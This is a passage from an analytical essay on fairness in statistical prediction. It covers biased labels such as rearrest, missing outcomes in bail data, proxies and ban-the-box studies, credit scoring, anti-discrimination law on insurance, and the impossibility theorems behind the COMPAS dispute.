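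The recorded traits do not support that causal reading. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so two people with identical inputs get identical scores. Any gap that remains after matching must come from inputs the researchers did not match on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but their list of variables includes neither a count of prior arrests nor income. It includes age, sex, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and a recommended level of supervision. If that recommendation is based on the score, matching on it removes part of the gap they want to measure. Differences in prior record could explain much of the estimate, whether or not those records fairly measure past behaviour.

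With the same methods, they also find that being married lowers a person's score by 31 to 33 percent. Married and unmarried defendants probably differ in many ways that these data leave out, such as prior record. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus advise researchers to check whether they have the right data for a causal claim and how far the claim depends on its assumptions. The COMPAS estimate does poorly on both counts, so it is better read as a gap between people with similar demographic and legal details.

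Other researchers think that gaps in scores and rearrests partly reflect real differences in risk. In a 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and others wrote that Black defendants had higher COMPAS scores partly because they had more prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied a different tool, used in federal probation. They traced 66 percent of the racial difference in its scores to criminal history and considered bias an unlikely explanation. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that criminal history is also a product of policing, so it has the same defect as the label.

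That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the whole gap is an error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after controlling for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. Those controls help explain why offending might differ between groups, but a risk prediction depends on whether it does. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes. If so, nobody can say confidently how much of the rearrest gap reflects a real difference in offending, and the share probably varies by offence. A tool trained on drug arrests has a much weaker claim to accuracy than one trained on arrests for violence.

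Zanger-Tishler and colleagues handle this uncertainty by simulating future offending under a range of assumptions about neighbourhoods, using 25,918 felony cases from one US county. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to get that record, and so may be less likely to offend again, although more likely to be arrested again. In the simulations, leaving out the neighbourhood improved the prediction of offending if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and worsened it if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

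Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a standard model on the COMPAS data and found that it made the disparity larger. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's output. This doesn't contradict the proof that calibrated predictions have the same average gap as the record, because the increase is in the decision gap, which compares the share of each group above a cutoff. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have a high-risk rating, and a model with no other information gives each person the rating that is more likely for their group, it will rate everyone in the first group as high risk and nobody in the second.

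Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then required the model to rate equal shares of Black and other defendants as low risk. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. They argue that this loss is misleading because it is measured against a biased record, and that the constraint could make the tool better at predicting violent crime. They did not measure violent crime, so this claim is untested, and they accept that a constraint could overcorrect. In the policing example, their argument would be correct if the true rates were equal, but wrong if police caught the same share of offenders in both groups.

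Their constrained model is a poor illustration in any case. When they compared its predictions with two-year rearrest records, it had rated 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others as low risk. (The article defines a "positive" prediction as high risk in one place and low risk in another, but either way about 98 percent of both groups get the same rating.) The model satisfies the constraint by hardly distinguishing between people, so it cannot be much use for predicting violence either.

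### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Some people have no recorded outcome because of an earlier decision. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. A model's training data therefore includes these outcomes only for released defendants, who may differ from those jailed.

Suppose that in each of two groups, half the defendants have a 10 percent chance of misconduct and half have a 30 percent chance, so the average is 20 percent. The judge can tell the two halves apart by their behaviour in court, but the model has no record of that behaviour. The judge is prejudiced against group B, and releases everyone in group A but only the safer half of group B. Among released defendants, the misconduct rate is 20 percent in A and 10 percent in B. A model trained on the released defendants will underestimate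 group B's average risk by half, and so will favour the group that the judge treated harshly.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth call this effect "bias reversal" in their 2020 paper *Bias In, Bias Out?*, which questions the common belief that a model trained on biased decisions must reproduce the bias. They show that the result depends on how the decisions affected the data and on the choice of label. If the designer trains the model to predict whether the judge jails someone, the label is the prejudiced decision, and the model learns that the judge jails half of group B and nobody in group A. If the judge had used only information that the model also has, and had released some defendants with each set of inputs, the released defendants would be a reliable guide to jailed defendants with the same inputs.

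Researchers using mortgage data can easily treat a lender's decision as if it were an outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study in which Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on US mortgage applications from 2019, with the lender's approval or denial as the label. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants whom the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, and false positives rose by 362 percent. A false positive in this study is an application that the model approved and a lender had denied. Because it isn't a loan that went unpaid, the increase doesn't measure what the constraint would cost lenders.

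When courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can use differences between judges to get around missing outcomes. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release many people whom the strict ones would have jailed. The 2018 study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, used this method in New York City. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare misconduct among the people still free, because all of them had recorded outcomes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) says the New York results imply that courts could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people without any increase in crime, and that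 Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used the same variation between judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group, including the people judges kept in jail. Suppose that when judges release 60 percent of a group, 12 percent of those released commit misconduct, and when judges release 80 percent, 16 percent do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an average risk of 20 percent. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), they concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

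This method relies on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. It also fills in only what the court would have recorded, so if police detect misconduct at different rates in the two groups, the completed record still contains that error.

### Disparities inherited from earlier decisions

Even a correct and complete label can leave a disparity that began with someone else's discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas distinguish direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, from systemic discrimination, in which discrimination elsewhere has already affected the characteristics the decision-maker uses. An employer who ignores sex entirely can still contribute to systemic discrimination.

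Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are highly able. A previous employer promoted 40 of the able men but only 20 of the able women, and promoted nobody else. The new employer hires everyone with a promotion on their record. It applies the same rule to all applicants and hires only able people, but an able man has an 80 percent chance of getting the job and an able woman has a 40 percent chance.

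An accurate predictor that used each applicant's sex would partly account for the problem. Of the 60 men without a promotion, 10 are able, so it would give each of them a 17 percent chance of being able. Of the 80 women without one, 30 are able, so it would give each of them a 38 percent chance. The average prediction is 50 percent for both groups. But if the employer has only 60 places, ranking by these predictions still fills them with the 40 promoted men and 20 promoted women. Better evidence about the unpromoted applicants, such as a work sample, could identify the 30 able women whom the earlier employer passed over.

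The earlier discrimination may also have changed the outcome itself. If promotion brought training, some of the women who were denied promotion will now really be less productive than the men who were promoted. A work sample would then show the gap, and an accurate model would predict it, even though discrimination was the cause.

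## Choosing what the predictor may know about a person

A designer worried about a gap can change the predictor's inputs. Removing group membership works badly if other inputs reveal it, or if it was correcting an error in them. Trouble shows up as predictions that are systematically too high or too low for one group. Removing a sensitive record, such as a criminal conviction, can lead decision-makers to guess at it from group membership, which hurts group members who have no record. Adding better evidence about each person can also fail, because the new evidence may be slanted against one group or much less informative about it. A designer can detect this only by checking accuracy in each group separately.

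### Removing group membership

A proxy is an input that carries information about group membership. Suppose ability averages 100 in group A and 90 in group B, the groups are equally large, and a group-blind predictor's only input is whether a person lives in the north or the south of a town. Ninety percent of group A live in the north and 90 percent of group B in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally able. The predictor then predicts 99 for everyone in the north, where nine people in ten belong to A, and 91 for everyone in the south. Predictions average 98.2 for A and 91.8 for B, so using the address reproduces 6.4 points of the 10-point gap.

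Inputs that look harmless can reveal traits such as religion or gender. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, recounts how Noah Deneau searched anonymised New York taxi data for drivers who were inactive at the five daily Muslim prayer times, and quickly found four who might fit. A flexible model can find such patterns without anyone looking for them. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of model on a lender's customer data. Most passed the tests of equal treatment once gender was removed as an input, but some highly non-linear models still failed. Some of the inputs responsible were only weakly correlated with gender, so a designer who screens inputs one at a time could easily miss them.

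Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in 2011, summarised by Hurlin and colleagues. The designer trains the model on group membership as well as the other inputs, so that those inputs don't absorb its effect, and then leaves out the group's coefficient when making predictions. In the town example, the full model assigns the whole 10-point difference to group and nothing to address. Without the group term, and with the same starting value for all, everyone gets a prediction of 95. If people in the north had higher ability within each group, perhaps because of better schools, the full model would estimate that effect and the final predictions would keep it.

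Pope and Sydnor's remedy makes predictions somewhat less accurate. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the mean squared error in the town example is 100 for a predictor that uses group membership, 109 for the ordinary blind predictor and 125 for theirs. The loss of accuracy can be small when the input is a test score. In the earlier example with the noisier test, their method lowers the slope from 0.56 to the within-group value of 0.5 and raises the error only from 55.6 to 56.25. The designer must have data on group membership, and the method can't separate the effect of group membership from the effect of an input that completely identifies the group, such as attendance at a women's college.

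In medicine, leaving out race can deny people a useful test. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson, 2024) examines the prediction of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. A family history of the disease is an important warning sign, but medical records document it less reliably for Black patients, and in these data it predicted cancer less well for them. The absence of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white patient. The race-blind model could not account for this difference and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the Black share of the high-risk group, the people a clinic would be most likely to screen.

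### Removing a criminal record

Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the initial job application but let them check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because about 25 percent of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6 percent of other Americans.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after 2015 laws barred employers there from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent the applications in pairs, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name, and assigned felony convictions at random. Many employers had never asked about records, so the laws did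 not change their forms and they served as a comparison group. In the 2016 working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, the gap in callback rates favoring white applicants rose from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points at stores that removed the question and fell from 2.7 to 2.2 points at the others. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these changes, about 3.7 points. In the published version, white applicants to the affected employers received 7 percent more callbacks than Black applicants before the law and 43 percent more after it.

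Agan's slides for the Minneapolis Fed (2018) give the callback rates at those employers:

| Applicants | Before, with a conviction | Before, no conviction | After, record hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

When employers could see applicants' criminal records, they treated Black and white applicants with the same record almost alike. Once they could no longer see the records, Black men without convictions lost about 3 points and white men with convictions gained about 6. This is what the theory of statistical discrimination predicts when a decision-maker loses individual evidence and relies on group averages instead.

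Employers seem to have overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. Suppose that hiding records produces a callback rate between the two earlier rates, weighted by the share of applicants the employer thinks have convictions. With the population figures of 25 and 6 percent, employers would have called back about 12.1 percent of Black applicants and 13.8 percent of white applicants, a gap of 1.7 points. The actual gap was 4.5 points. Employers called Black applicants as if 57 percent of them had convictions, and white applicants as if none did. This check is rough, because conviction rates are higher among young men than in the whole population, and an employer with few interview slots may react more than proportionately to a small difference in risk. But Agan and Starr interpret the results the same way. If they are right, the experiment mainly shows inaccurate statistical discrimination,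 and a model trained on correct data would have produced a smaller gap.

Effects on callbacks may also differ from effects on employment. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, points out that half of the fictitious applicants had records by design, and that real people with records may apply mostly to firms that don't ask about them. Using the earnings records of roughly 300,000 people with criminal histories, he found that Seattle's 2013 law had negligible effects on their employment and pay.

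Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced Black employment. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted them at different times. They estimated, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that the laws lowered the chance of being employed by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points for similar Hispanic men. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the earlier study had coded the laws. The result held up in the Current Population Survey, which Doleac and Hansen had relied on most. In the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should make an effect of that size easier to detect, Burton and Wasser could not rule out that there was no effect.

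Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019 and found no significant effect on employment among young Black men without a degree. They found a fall of 3 to 4 percentage points between 2004 and 2014, but traced it to laws that covered only state government jobs. They suspect this result is spurious because such laws apply to few employers. The experiment is good evidence about how some chain stores choose which applicants to call back, but there is little reason to be confident that the laws lowered Black employment nationally.

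Making criminal records easier to see can also do harm. The 2016 working paper describes Keith Finlay's study of states that put these records online. Black people without records did better in those states, but the net effect on young Black men appeared negative, because those with records lost more than the others gained.

### Adding better evidence

Job tests challenge the hope that better evidence helps, because minority applicants often score lower on them. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a US retail chain whose 1,363 stores switched from a paper form and an interview to a process that added a personality test. The test's 100 questions measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion, and a computer graded each applicant red, yellow or green. Stores adopted the test at different times between June 1999 and June 2000, so Autor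 and Scarborough could compare 8,363 workers hired with the test and 25,561 hired without it, while allowing for lasting differences between stores and for changes over time.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. Managers almost never hired anyone graded red. Yet the racial mix of hires changed by less than half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The workers hired with the test stayed in the job 10 to 12 percent longer, and the gain was about 23 days for Black and white workers alike. (It was smaller for Hispanic workers, but the difference could have been chance.)

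Autor and Scarborough explain this by comparing the test with the interviews. If managers' earlier judgements already reflected the average difference between groups, the test gave them no further reason to rate minority applicants lower. It helped managers choose better within each group. In theory, more precise evidence should slightly help the group with the lower average, because employers then give less weight to that average. Simulations put this effect close to zero at this chain, so the study is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

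It also can't show that the test was fair. Both groups would gain equally if the interviews and the test were both unbiased, but also if both were biased to the same degree. Autor and Scarborough favour the first explanation because it was the only one of six simulated scenarios that fitted the data. That conclusion depends on length of stay being a good measure of productivity. They also had no record of who applied before the test was introduced, so they had to assume the mix of applicants stayed the same.

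Drug tests seem to have had a larger effect on who got jobs. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, studied 14 US states that passed laws encouraging employers to test workers for drugs and seven that passed laws restricting it. After a state adopted an encouraging law, the share of low-skilled Black men working in industries where testing is common rose by 7 to 10 percent relative to states without one, and by up to 30 percent relative to states with restrictions. Their wages rose by about 3 to 4 percent in the first comparison and about 12 percent in the second. She could not see which employers tested, so the link to testing is indirect.

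These results fit the prediction that employers rely more on group membership when they know less about the person, but the employers may again have been wrong about the group. In surveys from 1990 to 2006, 13 percent of white and 12 percent of Black respondents reported using drugs in the past month. Wozniak cites evidence that people nevertheless believed drug use was much more common among Black Americans. Testing could have helped Black applicants by showing employers that a particular applicant did not use drugs, or by correcting employers' beliefs about the group. Her data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the surveys are right, an employer with accurate beliefs would have had little reason to expect more drug use from Black applicants.

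In credit, the designer can improve the model as well as the inputs. *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* (Goldsmith-Pinkham 2021) presents the results of *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Andreas Fuster, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther. They predicted serious default within three years from income, credit score, loan size and similar inputs, without race. They compared a traditional logistic regression with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The forest explained 14.3 percent more of the variation in defaults on loans not used to train it.

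More accurate predictions are more spread out around the same average, so some borrowers look safer than before and others look riskier. To see what this would mean for borrowers, the economists simulated competing lenders that used each model:

| Borrowers | Approved, traditional model | Approved, random forest | Interest rate relative to average, traditional model | Interest rate relative to average, random forest |
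|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |

The forest approved slightly more people in every group and slightly narrowed the approval gap between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, from 12.6 to 11.8 points. But it widened the gap in their average interest rates from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. Reconstructing race from the other inputs explains only a small part of the change. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of it to the forest's greater flexibility in how it relates those inputs to default, so a rule against proxies would not have prevented it.

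A better model cannot make up for missing information. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because these borrowers' credit reports often contain little history. Fitting a separate model to each group would not have solved the problem. As in the earlier example with a noisier test for one group, a creditworthy person with little credit history has difficulty standing out when lenders are selective. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. They assumed that lenders had the missing information, so the estimate shows how much lenders and borrowers could gain from better data, not how much any available data source would provide.

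### When the law forbids an accurate inference

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex even when, as Agan and Starr note, the generalisation behind the decision has empirical support. (Separate rules restrict some neutral practices that have unequal effects.)

The leading case is *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. Mortality tables and its own experience showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, and so draw their pensions for longer. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84 percent more than men on the same salary for the same monthly pension, so they took home less pay.

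The Court accepted the statistics, and Justice Stevens wrote that "Women, as a class, do live longer than men." But many women die earlier than the average man, and these women had paid the higher contributions without receiving a pension for longer. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", so the Court held that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating one of its members worse. The department objected that with equal contributions men would subsidise women. Stevens replied that insurance always makes some people subsidise others, and that nobody thinks it inherently unfair when people with unhealthy habits subsidise the pensions of people with healthier ones.

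This reasoning rules out the same-evidence gap in contributions without contradicting the claim that accuracy requires one. The average gap in life expectancy remains, and the pension fund still has to plan for it. In the European context, Charpentier describes an underlying conflict between each person's individual right to equal treatment and insurers' attempts to be fair to groups by matching each group's premiums to its average cost.

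The Court of Justice of the European Union faced that conflict in *Test-Achats* in 2011, after a Belgian consumer association challenged a law that let life insurers set premiums by sex. A 2004 EU directive generally banned such pricing but let member states exempt insurers when accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as in comparable situations, so an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not examine any mortality or accident figures, and its decision did not depend on their being wrong. The exemption ended on 21 December 2012.

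After that date insurers could not charge new customers different premiums because of their sex, but average premiums did not become equal. The European Commission's guidelines let insurers keep using factors correlated with sex if these were risk factors in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine. According to the British price-comparison site Confused.com, men were paying about £27 a year more than women for car insurance when the rule took effect and about £101 more four years later. Those averages aren't adjusted for what people drove or how much, so they don't show that insurers were evading the rule. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British quotes from before and after the change and found more direct evidence that insurers were using proxies for sex. For young drivers, premiums in mostly male occupations rose relative to those in mostly female ones. To the extent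 that insurers were using occupation as a proxy for sex, a young woman in a building trade was now charged more because of young men's driving records.

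## Choosing a fairness criterion when base rates differ

Even with a sound label and good inputs, a designer has to decide what counts as treating two groups fairly. The same model can be fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another. The best-known case is the dispute that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that gives US defendants risk scores from 1 to 10.

### The dispute over COMPAS

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists matched the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with later arrest records. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

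| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged defendants who were arrested again | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Unflagged defendants who were arrested again | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica objected that the error rates differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, while among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have gone unflagged. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally predictive for both groups. It cited the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

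Both sides described the scores correctly, although the journalists kept some reoffenders in the data whom they should have dropped. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this error raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and inflated the predictive values, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

Whether COMPAS was fair by Northpointe's standard also depends on which groups one compares. It was roughly fair by race but not by sex, since women it rated as high risk reoffended at a rate of 47.5 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

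### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever base rates differ. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and let FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates. Of the pN people with the outcome, the model flags (1 − FNR)pN. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

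FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. Here are two groups of 1,000 with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
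| People without the outcome | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

Group A has twice as many correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has twice as many false alarms. It has only two-thirds as many people without the predicted outcome, so its false positive rate is three times as high.

With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for Black and white defendants, COMPAS would still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff where the predictive values were about equal, so a different cutoff for everyone would not have settled the dispute.

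A designer can equalise the false positive rates and keep the PPV equal by letting the false negative rates differ, but one group's false negative rate may then be very high. In the example, lowering group A's false positive rate to 13.3 percent at the same PPV means missing 80 percent of the people in A who have the outcome. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the same change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to around 70 percent.

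A designer can instead equalise both error rates and let the positive predictive value (PPV) differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 in group A and 250 in group B have the outcome. In both groups, a model misses 40 percent of people with the outcome and wrongly flags 20 percent of people without it. A flag is then right 75 percent of the time in group A (300 out of 400) and 50 percent of the time in group B (150 out of 300). Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases, and notes that a designer could do it by using different cutoffs for the groups.

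### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

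The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so in each group

(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of 50 percent, this simplifies to x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 25 percent, it becomes x = (1 − y)/3. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone with the outcome must get a score of 100 percent and everyone else must get zero. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish one person's risk from another's.

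The proof does not depend on how a score is produced. The CCC report points out that the impossibility results also apply to decisions people make without algorithms, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by dropping COMPAS.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists including Thorndike had already proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that they could not all be satisfied at once. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount this history and prove a broad version of the conflict. Their three requirements are that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and that a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in both groups. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can meet any two of these requirements.

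Their title refers to a further theorem, that no finite checklist of criteria is enough to certify a model as fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, the groups will differ on some comparison not on the list, even when base rates are equal. But a difference on an arbitrary comparison need not be unfair to anyone.

Calibrated scores and equal error rates can sometimes coexist, although people often take the theorems to rule this out. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. For example, the model that wrongly flags 20 percent in both groups could give flagged people a score of 75 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B, and everyone else 33 percent in A and 14 percent in B. These scores are calibrated within groups, and a single cutoff of 40 percent reproduces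 the flags and their equal error rates. The PPV still differs between the groups, and so do the average scores of people with the same outcome. Whether real data permit such scores depends on how well the inputs predict the outcome in each group.

Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker criterion. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines one called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and it can be satisfied together with equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

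### When the criteria hold approximately

Small departures from equality may be acceptable, so the size of the conflict matters. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) also show that the conflict weakens gradually as the criteria loosen, but they warn that their formula is not a tight bound. Neither result gives the size of the remaining gaps in a typical case.

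Suppose the base rates in two groups are 50 and 40 percent, and in both groups a model catches 90 percent of people with the outcome and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90 percent in one group and 86 percent in the other, a difference many people would tolerate. For a less accurate model that catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, the PPVs are 67 and 57 percent. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and colleagues, 2023) tested models on five real datasets and found that, within a small margin of error, many could equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV together, even when base rates differed moderately.

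COMPAS predicts too poorly to benefit much from this. If its error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, its flags would have been right for 70 percent of the Black defendants it flagged and 59 percent of the white defendants it flagged.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an exact equation for the total. They measure miscalibration as the difference in actual outcomes between groups at the same score, and imbalance as the difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets a weight that depends on how many people it involves and how evenly the groups are mixed among them. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

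miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

Suppose that, in the two groups whose false positive rates were 40 and 13.3 percent, each flagged person gets a score of 60 percent. Everyone else gets the actual rate among unflagged people in their group, which is 40 percent in A and 13.3 percent in B. The mean squared error is then 0.193. Group A makes up 67 percent of the people with the outcome and 40 percent of those without it, a difference of 0.267, so the total is 0.193 × 0.267, or about 0.052. All of it is imbalance, because the scores are calibrated within groups. The average score for people without the outcome is 48 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and for people with the outcome it is 52 percent in A and 41 percent in B.

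Better prediction therefore reduces the total gap, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of gap for another. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness adjustments mostly exchanged gaps in this way. Large gaps can remain even when the total is small, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### What the theorems add to Phelps's model

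The theorems apply to Phelps's employer because the groups have different averages and the employer cannot predict perfectly. The employer's best predictions are calibrated within each group, but on average they differ between equally able people from different groups.

The group-blind predictor gives equally able people the same predictions on average, whichever group they belong to, because the test is equally noisy for both groups. But its predictions are not calibrated within groups. Here, choosing between the two criteria means choosing whether the predictor may use group membership. In the earlier example with the noisier test, treating equally able people alike raised the mean squared error by about 11 percent.

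When outcomes are measured on a scale, it is sometimes possible to avoid this choice. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the groups' average outcomes differ, yet an imperfect predictor is calibrated within each group and gives people with the same outcome the same average prediction regardless of group.

Phelps's model predicts what an employer will do if the aim is to minimise error. The impossibility theorems rule out certain combinations of fairness criteria without assuming anything about a decision-maker's aim, so they cannot show that a disparity is rational unless someone adds a premise about that aim. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they do not recommend one criterion over another.

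The theorems also take the recorded base rates as given, including any distortion from using rearrest as the label. They do not imply that those rates will stay the same. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier.

### The case for calibration

When a score is miscalibrated for one group, the person using it has a reason to correct for that. A judge who knows that a flag is right 75 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent in group B has a reason to treat flagged people from A more severely. Kleinberg and colleagues argue for calibration on this basis. Elzayn and Goldin add that such a correction would itself be statistical discrimination. A designer who equalises error rates by making the score mean different things for different groups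 may only pass the use of group membership on to the judge.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor measure of how a decision-maker treats people, because they shift with the distribution of risk in each group. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A in the earlier example, none of whom would reoffend, and the model correctly rates them all as low risk. The number of people in the group who would not reoffend doubles to 1,000, so the false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 percent. The system now looks better by this measure, even though the model treats every original defendant as before and 500 harmless people have been arrested.

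This objection is a convincing reason not to use a false positive rate as a target, but calibration can also be manipulated, as the redlining example showed. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore don't treat calibration as sufficient. They want designers to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then apply the same cutoff to everyone. They argue that equalising error rates instead often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk and vice versa.

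That advice presupposes that the decision-maker's goal is worth serving. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias measure departures from the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and leave out the welfare of disadvantaged groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly concede the point, accepting that lending standards that differ by group might be justified if they improved the long-run distribution of wealth.

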